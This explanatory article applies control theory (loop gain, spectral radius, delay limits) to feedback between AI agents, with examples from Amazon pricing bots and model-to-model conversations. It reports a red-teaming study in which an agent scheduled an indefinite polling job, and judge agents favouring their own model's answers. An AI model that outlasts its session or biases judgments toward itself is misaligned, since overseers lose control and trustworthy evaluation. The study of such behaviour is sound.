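# Stability of feedback loops between AI agents

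## How agents that react to each other form a loop

A feedback loop between AI agents forms when one agent's output changes what a second agent observes, and the second agent's response then changes what the first one observes. An agent here is any program that repeatedly observes something, decides and acts. Many current agents are language models, but a program with a fixed two-line rule also counts. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, count a heating controller as an agent, along with systems whose next action nobody can predict. Programs that react to each other can settle into a steady state, swing back and forth or keep escalating, and any of these can happen even if each program behaves acceptably when tested alone.

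Most of the vocabulary for such loops comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. In their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray define feedback as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. One of their examples is the governor on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls moves apart and closes the throttle. This slows the engine, and the balls move back together. Because the engine and the governor each affect the other, an engineer has to analyse them together.

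### Two response rules joined in a circle

The simplest description of an agent is a response rule that gives an output for each observation. This rule is the agent's policy, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. Coupling is any path by which one agent's output changes another agent's observations. The path may be a direct message or something the agents share, such as a price, a queue or a file.

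In a hypothetical example, a drafting agent writes a report, a reviewing agent returns comments, and the drafting agent writes a new version whose length depends on the number of comments. If a 1,200-word draft draws 30 comments, and 30 comments lead to another 1,200-word draft, the pair has reached an equilibrium, a state that the agents' responses to each other leave unchanged.

Now someone pastes in 100 extra words. The reviewing agent makes one more comment for every 40 words above 1,200, so it makes 2.5 extra comments on average. The drafting agent adds 20 words for every comment above 30, so the next draft runs 50 words over. The one after that runs 25 over, and the draft drifts back to 1,200. This equilibrium is stable because the loop returns to it after a small disturbance. Control theorists often use the word more loosely. *Dynamic Behavior*, a chapter summary on FBSwiki, the textbook's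 companion site, calls an equilibrium stable if nearby states stay near it, and "asymptotically stable" if they also converge to it. Here, "stable" always means asymptotically stable.

Let x(t) stand for the number of words above 1,200 in round t. The whole loop then reduces to one line:

x(t+1) = a x(t)

The factor a is the loop gain. Here it is the product of the two responses, 20 words per comment times one comment per 40 words, or 0.5. After t rounds, the disturbance is aᵗ times its original size. A different drafting rule with the same equilibrium of 1,200 words and 30 comments gives a different a, even though the reviewing agent behaves as before.

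| Drafting agent's response to each extra comment | a | Words above or below 1,200, rounds 0 to 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 20 words | 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 | smooth decay |
| cuts 20 words | −0.5 | 100, −50, 25, −12.5, 6.3, −3.1 | alternating decay |
| adds 48 words | 1.2 | 100, 120, 144, 173, 207, 249 | runaway |
| cuts 48 words | −1.2 | 100, −120, 144, −173, 207, −249 | growing alternation |

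The sign of a determines whether the draft alternates between too long and too short. The disturbance dies out if the absolute value of a is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and stays the same size if it is exactly 1.

Feedback is positive when a is positive, so that a disturbance comes back with the same sign, and negative when a is negative, so that it comes back with the opposite sign. Either kind can be stable or unstable, as the table shows. Åström and Murray describe positive feedback as destabilising, as in the howl of a microphone turned up too high, and it does tend to be. Even when positive feedback is too weak to grow without limit, it amplifies a sustained disturbance. If somebody pastes in 100 extra words every round, the excess settles at 100/(1 − a), which is 200 words for a = 0.5 but only about 67 for a = −0.5. Negative feedback that is too strong overcorrects, and each correction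 then needs a larger one.

### Where the straight line fails

Few real agents add exactly 20 words per comment at every length. Their responses are curves. Close to an equilibrium, though, any smooth curve looks nearly straight, which is why the one-line equation is useful outside invented examples. If f gives the next state of the loop from the present one, and x* is the equilibrium, then for a small disturbance e

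f(x* + e) ≈ x* + f′(x*) e

so the slope f′(x*) takes the place of a. When several agents or several quantities interact, a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope, and the test becomes whether its spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) applies this test to agents that act on an environment with a persistent memory, and limits its stability claims to local behaviour. If the test succeeds, the loop recovers from disturbances that are small enough. How large a disturbance it can take is a separate matter, and the slope contains no information about it.

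The straight line correctly predicts that the loop will leave its equilibrium, but it cannot predict where the loop will end up, as the last row of the table shows. At round 15 the equation gives a draft of minus 341 words. A real drafting agent would stop at zero, and with that floor the loop ends in a permanent alternation between an empty draft and one of 2,640 words. Control theorists call this a limit cycle, a bounded oscillation that repeats without dying out or growing.

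The approximation fails more completely for an agent that responds to a threshold, such as one that approves or rejects, or buys or doesn't. Its response has no defined slope at the threshold and a slope of zero everywhere else, which would suggest that the agent doesn't react to anything. Åström and Murray discuss the same kind of rule in on-off control, where a simple thermostat applies full heat below the target and none above it. The rule overreacts, because a tiny change in temperature can move the output over its whole range, and the system usually oscillates.

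It isn't clear what counts as a small disturbance in text, since adding the word "not" to an instruction changes one word but may reverse the reply. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) concludes that exact local linearisation is "generally unavailable" for the visible text of a loop, and that researchers need empirical substitutes, in which they disturb the loop with a known amount of text and check whether it returns to its earlier state. Researchers can still describe loops in terms of attractors (states or regions toward which a system moves). In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a language model repeatedly transformed its own output, and the wording of the prompt determined whether successive texts converged on a dense cluster or kept wandering. This loop had one model, so it is only indirect evidence about two agents, but it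 suggests that changing a prompt can have the same effect as changing 0.5 to 1.2 in the equation.

A language model usually draws its next word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Identical inputs can therefore produce different outputs, so even a stable loop keeps fluctuating around its resting point. In the linear loop, if each round adds independent noise with variance σ², the long-run variance is σ²/(1 − a²). The fluctuations therefore get larger as the loop approaches the stability boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 words, the long-run standard deviation is about 23 words when a = 0.5 and about 64 when a = 0.95.

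Random sampling can also change an agent's answer, which can look like a reaction to another agent. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o debate exam questions on which the copies disagreed. In 37% of agent-question pairs, the agent changed its answer without seeing any other agent's answer, so counting every change as influence would have overestimated the coupling. Some coupling was real, though. Among the pairs in which the answer didn't change in this control, 29.3% moved to another agent's answer once the agents could see each other's positions.

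Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey which parts of the classical theory engineers can still use when a language model supervises a physical control system. They treat the model as a random component that outputs only discrete values and is sometimes wrong. They represent its response time as a delay, its division of numbers into tokens as rounding, and a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size. Classical tools then apply, assuming large errors are suitably rare. Du and Chan offer the resulting stability condition as a design template, not a theorem, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

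### Pipelines, loops and settled mistakes

Many failures that spread between agents involve no feedback, though people often call them feedback problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents deployed across organisations, uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for a common pattern in which one agent passes on an erroneous output and the next accepts it as valid. If the agents are arranged in a sequence and nothing returns to the start, this is a pipeline, or in control terms an open loop.

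An early error in a pipeline can corrupt many later stages. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of coordinated agents built on Claude models, the experimenters planted a single error at the first stage of pipelines three to seven stages deep. For latent failures such as a polluted context or a premature action, the average number of later stages corrupted rose from 0.93 in the shortest pipeline to 4.67 in the longest. This growth is linear, at roughly 0.9 for every stage added, and it ends where the pipeline ends. Errors in calling a tool did not spread, because the agents recomputed the result themselves. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports on a financial-analysis pipeline in which each agent saw only its predecessor's text. A check at the end reduced the share of surviving hallucinations only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because the agents' rewriting had destroyed the information needed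 to verify the original claim.

In a closed loop, by contrast, an agent's output returns to its own input, so a disturbance can go round any number of times. No agent has to make a mistake for this to happen. In the drafting example with a = 1.2, the 100 extra words may be good ones, and both agents follow their rules throughout. One can identify a loop by tracing whether any agent's actions affect its own later observations. This takes some care, because the return path may not be part of the official design. For example, a pipeline is a loop if its last agent writes to a memory that its first agent reads in the next run.

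A loop can be stable and still settle at a bad equilibrium, because stability only means that the loop returns to an equilibrium. Åström and Murray explain that even a simple controller, which corrects in proportion to the error, often comes to rest away from its target. For example, if holding a room at the set temperature takes some heat, and the heat depends only on the error, then some error has to remain.

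The loop is clearer in debates between language models. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano choose stock portfolios, see one another's choices and revise them over seven rounds. In a second task, six identical agents judged which of two AI-written answers was better. At low sampling temperatures, both groups settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The first group put too much weight on American shares, and the second preferred the judging model's own answers. Performance also fell, measured by returns relative to the world market in the first task and by agreement with human judges in the second. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted their initial bias better.

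The model that Okawa adapts from the physics of magnets shows how this can happen. Let m be the average opinion in a large group choosing between two options, from −1 (everyone for one option) to +1 (everyone for the other). Then

m(t+1) = tanh[β(J m(t) + h)]

where J is the strength of the pull toward other agents' opinions, h is a leaning that all the agents share, and β is large when there is little randomness. With h = 0, an even split is an equilibrium, and the slope there is βJ. If βJ is 0.8, a small majority melts away. If it is 1.2, the majority grows until the curve of the tanh function flattens out, at m ≈ 0.66, which means about 83% on one side. At this new equilibrium the slope is only about 0.68, so the group now corrects small departures from its lopsided view. Even a slight shared leaning h is enough to choose the side. Lower temperature means larger β, so removing randomness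 can push the even split past the point at which it stops being stable.

Equating β with the inverse of the sampling temperature is a modelling assumption. In groups of three to ten agents, the transition is gradual rather than sharp, as the theory predicts for small groups. Hao and colleagues found that the changes of answer they traced to other agents included both corrections and new errors, and they conclude that convergence alone is an ambiguous signal of value.

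### The subject in AI safety

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, includes these dynamics in its taxonomy of AI risks. The taxonomy has three failure modes: miscoordination, where agents with shared goals fail to cooperate; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate but shouldn't. It also has seven risk factors that underlie these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. "Destabilising dynamics" covers agents that adapt to one another and so create dangerous feedback loops. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the report in February 2025, it wrote that most of the dynamics in the taxonomy had not yet emerged.

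By July 2026, the idea had appeared in guidance for companies. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors, came with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of the report's ten principles is "multi-agent stability", under which deployers should test how agents behave together even when each has passed its own safety evaluation. The report uses "stability" more broadly than control theorists do, to mean resilience against any failure that arises from interaction, including coordination failures and cascades that never return to their source. It also treats multi-agent risk as one of the less mature parts of the field.

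Darius and colleagues point out that, in systems generally, good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, which is the reason for testing agents together. For feedback loops, this leaves open what makes a loop unstable and whether an engineer should attribute the instability to an agent's policy or to the way the agents are connected. In the drafting example, a smaller response from either agent would bring the loop back under control, so curing the problem by changing one agent does not show that this agent was at fault.

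## Loop gain and runaway growth

The loop gain is the product of all the responses around a loop, so an engineer can't tell from one response alone whether the loop is stable. A loop in which one agent doubles everything it receives will still settle if another agent passes on only a third.

### The $23 million book

In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print developmental biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, above $23 million. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that a postdoc in Eisen's lab had gone to buy a copy. Used copies started at $35.54, but a seller called profnath listed a new one at $1,730,045.91, and another called bordeebook listed one at $2,198,177.95, a price recorded in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

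Eisen watched the listing and worked out both rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. If p is profnath's price and b is bordeebook's, one daily cycle is

p(t+1) = 0.9983 b(t)

b(t+1) = 1.270589 p(t+1) = 1.268 b(t)

The loop gain is about 1.268, so prices rose by 27% a day and doubled in a little under three days.

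The recorded prices fit this closely. Two cycles from $2,198,177.95 give $3,536,675.16, and Eisen noted $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. Ten cycles multiply the starting price by 10.78, to about $23,698,697. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, and rounding in the published multipliers could easily account for the $41 difference. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN, dates Eisen's observations from April 8 to April 18, which is long enough for ten daily cycles. The match shows that the gain stayed constant while the price grew more than tenfold, but it doesn't confirm a forecast made in advance, because Eisen inferred the multipliers from the same listings.

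Neither rule is explosive alone. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, bordeebook's program would ask $127.06 and leave it there. Eisen's guess was that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed the markup to cover buying one from somebody else, which would make the rule sensible enough. (Whether either rule was at fault is a separate question, which comes up later.)

With profnath's rule unchanged, prices would have fallen if bordeebook's multiplier had been below 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. At a multiplier of 1.001, for example, the gain would have been 0.9993 and prices would have taken about 987 days to halve. Because both rules only multiply, prices would have kept falling toward zero, though in practice they would have stopped at whatever minimum the sellers had set. A rule that also adds a fixed amount can make prices settle above zero. If bordeebook had charged 0.9 times profnath's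 price plus $10, the gain would have been 0.898 and bordeebook's price would have settled at $98.49 from any starting point.

Adding or subtracting a fixed amount in each response moves the equilibrium but doesn't affect the gain. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that sellers' software can keep a price, for example, $1 below a rival's. This response has a slope of one, so if two sellers both use the rule, the loop gain is also one and the price falls by $2 every cycle until it hits a floor.

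### Amplification below a gain of one

In the drafting example, a gain of 0.5 turned 100 extra words a round into a lasting excess of 200. The doubling comes from adding up what is left of each round's push. For a push of one unit a round and a positive gain g below one, the newest unit arrives whole, the previous one has shrunk to g, the one before that to g², and the total approaches

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

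At g = 0.9, the loop amplifies the push to ten times its original size. In the $98.49 example, raising the fixed part by $1 would raise bordeebook's price by $9.85.

High gain also makes the loop slow to settle. At g = 0.5 it covers 95% of the distance to its new level in five rounds, while at g = 0.9 it needs 29. Someone who watches the second loop for only ten rounds sees the total climb to 6.5 and may well mistake it for a runaway. The increments distinguish the two cases, since they shrink in an amplifying loop and grow in a runaway. Small errors in the gain also have a large effect on amplification when the gain is near one. An increase from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the amplification from 2 to about 2.2, but an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 10 to 20.

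### More than two responses

When several agents react to one another, they form many loops at once, so the loop gain can't be computed as a single product. The responses can instead be written as a matrix A, where the entry in row i and column j is agent i's response to a unit change in agent j. A vector of disturbances x then evolves as x(t+1) = A x(t), and the spectral radius of A gives the long-run growth factor per round.

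Take two agents that each retain half of their own deviation from the previous round and pick up 0.4 of the other's:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 0.4 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.4 x₁(t) + 0.5 x₂(t)

Alone, either agent halves its deviation every round. Coupled, the pair has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so a deviation that both agents share shrinks by only 10% a round. If the cross-responses rise from 0.4 to 0.6, the larger eigenvalue becomes 1.1 and a shared deviation grows by 10% a round, even though every matrix entry is well below one. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ replaces 1/(1 − g) for calculating the eventual effect of a constant push. With cross-responses of 0.4, a constant unit push on the first agent eventually moves it by 5.6 and the second agent by 4.4. Without the coupling, the first agent would move by 2 and the second would not move.

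The spectral radius measures growth per round. Two agents that react only to each other need two rounds for one trip around the loop, so their spectral radius is the square root of the loop gain, which measures growth per trip. For the booksellers, the spectral radius is 1.126 per repricing, and there are two repricings a day.

With three agents, stability depends as much on how the agents are connected as on how strongly each one responds. Every link in this table has a strength of 0.6, and a disturbance of 100 units starts at one agent.

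| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Total disturbance after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| two agents, each reacting to the other | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| three agents in a line, with no return path | 0 | 0 |
| three agents in a one-way ring | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| three agents, each reacting to both others | 1.2 | 249 |

A third identical agent can therefore turn a stable pair into an unstable group if each agent adds up what it receives. If each agent instead averaged what it received from the other two, the spectral radius would stay at 0.6.

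The spectral radius also doesn't measure how much a disturbance can grow in the first few rounds. If one agent multiplies what it receives by 5 and the other by 0.1, the loop gain is 0.5 and the loop is stable, but a disturbance of one unit can still grow to five before it fades.

Researchers have begun to write such matrices for language models. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes the early spread of an error through a group of agents as

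s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

where s is the error level at each agent, A records who is exposed to whom, β is an agent's susceptibility and δ is the rate at which errors fade. The error grows if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. With illustrative values of β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, two agents reading each other have a growth factor of 0.9, and three agents all reading one another have 1.1. *From Spark to Fire* fits β and δ to observed runs, so the numbers depend on the model of spread that it assumes. When δ comes out close to zero, the formula predicts early growth for any loop, however weak its coupling.

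*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies the same test to a matrix built from the probabilities that agents adopt one another's claims. In the paper, this matrix can change from round to round, so the test is reliable only while the changes are small. Suppose agent 1 takes on twice agent 2's disturbance in odd rounds, agent 2 takes on twice agent 1's in even rounds, and nothing else carries over. Each round's matrix has a spectral radius of zero, yet a disturbance can quadruple every two rounds.

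Some published spectral radii are above one because of how the matrix is built. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three copies of a DeepSeek model judge one another's answers and recorded how far each copy's preferred reasoning strategies shifted. The matrix of these shifts had a spectral radius of 1.299 when the copies had different judging instructions and 1.498 when all had neutral ones. But Liu puts ones on the diagonal and acknowledges that any positive influence between agents then pushes the spectral radius above one. Subtracting the diagonal leaves about 0.3 and 0.5. These aren't loop gains either, because each entry gives the relative size of a shift over 20 rounds of judging but not its sign, so random drift also counts as influence.

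*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the matrix form of 1/(1 − g) to rank communication networks before anyone runs them. It scales the links out of each agent to sum to one and multiplies them by 0.9 at every step. If every agent passes messages on, the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is exactly 10. This eigenvalue separates networks with loops from networks without them, which is one of the uses the paper proposes, but it doesn't measure how strongly a given model responds.

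### What ends a runaway

Exponential growth soon reaches a limit. A 500-word message that gets 20% longer each round passes 200,000 words in the 33rd round. By then it will have exceeded either the context window of many models (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or the budget for the run. Doubling the limit allows only about four more rounds.

Some limits stop runaway growth at a new equilibrium. If bordeebook's program had contained a ceiling of $500, its price would have climbed to $500 and stayed there, with profnath at $499.15. At the ceiling, a small change in profnath's price no longer changes bordeebook's, so the loop gain is zero and the loop is stable. Engineers call this saturation. It can also be gradual, as in Okawa's model of group opinion, where the response flattens as the majority grows. A spending cap or a limit on turns instead stops the agents altogether and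 leaves the gain unchanged.

Human intervention ended the book's climb, but apparently only for a few days. On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on April 23. Four more cycles at the old gain would have raised the two prices to about $275 and $349, so the second climb was slower, and a rule or its timing may have changed. Resetting a price changes the loop's state but not its gain, so if the gain is above one, the price will climb again from the lower level.

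### Conversations that keep going

Two language models that answer each other also form a loop, and the number of messages is one thing that can grow in it. If every message gets exactly one reply, the gain is one, and the exchange continues at a constant rate until something stops it. If a message gets R replies on average and R is below one, the exchange ends after an average of 1/(1 − R) messages, counting the first.

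*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest well-described case, from a two-week attempt to make language-model agents misbehave on a private chat server. In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), or fewer than 7,000 a day. During that time, the agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

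Telling agents to reply to everything effectively sets the gain to one, so this case shows that agents will follow such an instruction for a long time. It does not show that they fall into loops unprompted. In another test, the researcher only asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier posts for those of a second copy of itself, but the exchange ended after about six minutes without intervention.

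Shapira and colleagues designed these tests after an earlier scare, in which two agents seemed unable to stop answering each other and their owner shut one down. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages and prompting them to write more. These prompts seem to have kept the loop going when it would otherwise have died out, but from the outside it was easy to mistake for a loop that sustained itself.

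On a larger scale, conversations between agents have mostly died out quickly. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) analysed 223,317 comments from the first week of Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post. Most comments never received a direct reply, two agents rarely answered each other, and replies usually came within seconds if they came at all. Thread depth is better evidence of gain than the average number of replies per comment, which is always below one in a finished archive because each reply is itself a comment. Most comments were attached directly to the original post, and threads were much shallower than in a comparison sample from Reddit. This suggests a conversational gain well below one, though Eziz notes that the site's ranking or moderation could produce the same pattern.

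*MoltGraph* (2026) portrays the same network as more active. In one Moltbook community, other agents commented on the same post after 97.32% of comments by three accounts, and *MoltGraph* concludes that such comments prompt other agents to act. But a busy post attracts later comments anyway. The percentage is also identical for all three accounts, which suggests that they were commenting on the same posts. Neither study estimated a loop gain.

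### Conversations that escalate

Emotional tone can also intensify from one message to the next. Anthropic described a case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical document released with the model. Its researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom", and collected 200 conversations of 30 turns. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness, moved on to profuse thanks, and in most cases ended up producing talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The model also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a task or role to perform. When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually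 before the more exotic material appeared.

Conversations between later models end differently. Anthropic reported 200 such conversations for each of several models in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

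The pattern appears in more than one company's models. In an informal trial described in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept issuing new versions of a template for a "Growth Contract" that neither could fill in. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) paired two different models without instructions, and many of the conversations became repetitive and stayed that way. The experiment cut off every message at 50 tokens, often mid-sentence, which may have encouraged the repetition.

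A common explanation for the drift is that feedback strengthens a slight inclination, such as Claude's toward being nice, as copies of the model respond to one another. An interviewer in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* attributes this explanation to Scott Alexander, who wrote *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. If the gain is above one, any small inclination would grow until the language can't become more extreme. If the gain is below one, the inclination could still build up to a limit, because each message adds it again. At a gain of 0.9, for example, the conversation would settle at ten times the original inclination, and the loop would be stable.

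None of these reports measured a gain, and transcripts alone can't show whether a loop is running away or is stable under a constant push. There is some evidence that it is stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had seven models debate 20 controversial topics and found that conversations between copies of one model moved toward end points that depended on the model, not on the topic. A stable loop under a constant push would behave this way, because its end point doesn't depend on where it started. But a runaway loop would also end in one place if the same bias always pushed it in the same direction. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to insert an outside message partway through and see whether its effect shrinks or grows over the following turns.

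Stable and runaway loops can need different repairs. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one Claude model ran a small office shop and another acted as its chief executive. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", a habit that more aggressive prompting eventually curbed. If the loop was stable, the new prompts only had to weaken the agents' inclination to talk this way or lower the gain somewhat, and the excess would have shrunk in proportion. If it was a runaway, weakening the inclination would only have delayed the escalation, so the prompts must have brought the gain below one or made the agents stop earlier.

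## Delay and oscillation

In the examples so far, each agent responds to the latest output, but agents often work from older output. A reviewing agent may still be commenting on one draft after the drafting agent has written two more, and a monitoring agent may read a log that is ten minutes behind. The error has changed by the time the correction arrives, so a correction sized for the old error can be far too large for the present one.

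Suppose the reviewing agent in the drafting example now asks for a cut of 70% of the excess, and the drafting agent cuts exactly that much. If the reviewing agent reads the current draft each time, a draft 100 words over its target is 30 words over after one round and 9 over after two. Now suppose the reviewing agent reads each draft two rounds late, and the draft has been 100 words over for some time. The first request removes 70 words and leaves the draft 30 over. The next two drafts the reviewing agent reads are still 100 words over, so it asks for another 70-word cut each time, and after three rounds the draft is 110 words too short. The reviewing agent then reads the version that was 30 words over and asks for a further cut of 21 words.

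### The delay threshold

Let e(t) be the error in round t, b the fraction of the observed error that each correction removes, and d the age of the observation in rounds. Then

e(t+1) = e(t) − b e(t−d)

At d = 0, the agent reacts to the current error and the equation reduces to e(t+1) = (1 − b) e(t). The loop gain is 1 − b, so the loop is stable for any b between 0 and 2. With a delay of d rounds, it is stable exactly when

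0 < b < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, gives the same condition in terms of a cosine and credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis.

The formula comes from finding when the loop can sustain an oscillation of constant size. Substituting e(t) = zᵗ into the equation gives zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + b = 0. Each solution z, which may be complex, is a growth factor per round, and the loop is stable if every solution has an absolute value below 1. (This is the spectral-radius test again, with past errors that still await a response included in the loop's state.) As b rises from zero, the loop first becomes unstable when a pair of solutions reaches the unit circle at angles ±θ. At that point b equals the distance between z and 1, which is 2 sin(θ/2), and the smallest angle that satisfies the equation is θ = π/(2d + 1).

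The angle also gives the period of the oscillation at the boundary, which is 4d + 2 rounds. A quarter of that period is d + ½ rounds, about as long as the delay, so the strongest correction arrives roughly when the error is passing through zero and no correction is needed.

| Delay d | Ceiling for b | Period at the ceiling, in rounds | Largest b with no overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
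| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |

When the delay d is long, the strongest safe correction is close to π/(2d + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves it. At short delays, miscounting by one round makes a large difference. For example, an engineer who mistakes a delay of zero rounds for a delay of one will put the strongest safe correction at 1 when it is actually 2.

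The last column, dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹, gives the largest b at which an error that has been constant for a while shrinks to zero without changing sign. When b is between this value and the ceiling, the loop overshoots and swings back but still recovers. At a delay of five rounds, overshoot begins at less than a quarter of the correction strength that causes instability, so overshoot alone does not show that a loop is unstable.

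Both runs in the table below have a delay of two rounds, for which the ceiling is 0.618. In each run, the error is 1 at the start and has been 1 for at least two rounds.

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −1.31 |
| 5 | −0.75 | −1.03 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.26 |
| 7 | −0.13 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
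| 10 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

Both errors fall past zero and come back, and the difference shows only in the size of successive peaks. The next peak is −0.41 with b = 0.5 and −1.82 with b = 0.7. In the long run, the swings shrink by about 6% a round with b = 0.5 and grow by about 4% a round with b = 0.7. Without the delay, either correction would have removed the error smoothly, and b = 0.7 would have done it faster.

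The same thing happens when agents act continuously instead of in rounds. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) describes a system that moves toward its target at a rate of k times the error. Without a delay, it settles smoothly. Frank shows that with k = 5, a delay of 0.25 time units produces swings that die out, and a delay of 0.33 makes the system unstable. The system becomes unstable when the delay exceeds π/(2k), which is about 0.314 for k = 5.

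Stability depends on the total correction. If several agents correct one shared error from the same old reading, their values of b add up.

### From growing swings to a limit cycle

In the linear equation, the swings at b = 0.7 grow forever, but real agents can make only limited corrections. Suppose the reviewing agent never asks for a change of more than 70 words in a round. Small errors still grow, because the cap doesn't affect them. Corrections to large errors stop at 70 words, and the draft ends up repeating the same ten lengths, measured in words above or below the target: −105, −35, 35, 105, 129.5, 105, 35, −35, −105, −129.5.

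This is a limit cycle, which the Complexity Science Doctoral Training Centre's *Nonlinear oscillations* defines more strictly as an isolated closed trajectory. A closed trajectory is one that repeats, and it is isolated if no other closed trajectory lies right next to it, so the loop determines the size of the swing. In the drafting example, a starting excess of 10 words grows into a swing of about the same size as before, and an excess of 1,000 words shrinks to that size. A linear loop with b exactly at its ceiling also repeats forever, but doubling the initial error doubles the swing, so the loop has a continuous range of closed trajectories and no limit cycle.

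The linear equation holds only near the equilibrium, so it can show that the equilibrium is unstable but not that a limit cycle surrounds it. *Bifurcations of Maps* (Meijer, 2019) describes two cases for systems that update in rounds. If the crossing is supercritical, a stable closed curve appears around the equilibrium just as the equilibrium becomes unstable, and the state circles along it, not always repeating exactly. If the crossing is subcritical, an unstable closed curve shrinks onto the equilibrium and vanishes, and nothing nearby contains the error. The system may then move to a distant state, or the error may grow without limit. Agents can produce the subcritical case if their corrections grow more than proportionally with the error. Before the threshold, such a loop recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones.

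One of Meijer's examples is a population whose growth depends on how crowded it was one step earlier:

x(t+1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t−1))

Small deviations from the population's equilibrium follow e(t+1) = e(t) − (r − 1) e(t−1), the delay equation with d = 1 and b = r − 1. The equilibrium is stable only while b is below 1, so it should become unstable at r = 2, where Meijer locates the change. At r = 2.1, the population circles its old equilibrium on a closed curve. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) proves that swings also stay bounded in a model of a population policed using outdated information, but the proof depends on that model's equations.

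A short record can't establish a limit cycle either, because a slowly fading oscillation looks much the same. With b = 0.6 and a delay of two rounds, for example, the loop is stable, but each swing is only about 8% smaller than the swing one full cycle earlier.

### A model of delayed verification

Many systems of language-model agents include a verifier, an agent that checks the others' claims and sends back corrections. Checking takes time, during which the other agents keep talking. Itkin models this as a feedback loop in which the verifier's corrections can be too strong given its delay. A revision of the paper, dated September 16, 2026, corrects an error in how the first version counted delays and withdraws several of that version's conclusions.

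In the model, each agent's belief has a signed error, like a numerical estimate that is too high or too low. In every round the agents move toward the beliefs of those they listen to, while the verifier pushes each agent back in proportion to the error it had δ rounds earlier:

e(t+1) = e(t) − ηL e(t) − ηκ e(t−δ) + ηg

Here e is the list of the agents' errors, η is the step size, κ is the strength of the verifier's correction, which Itkin calls the dose, and g is a constant push from faulty agents. The matrix L is a grounded Laplacian that records who listens to whom, including links to any agents that always hold the true belief.

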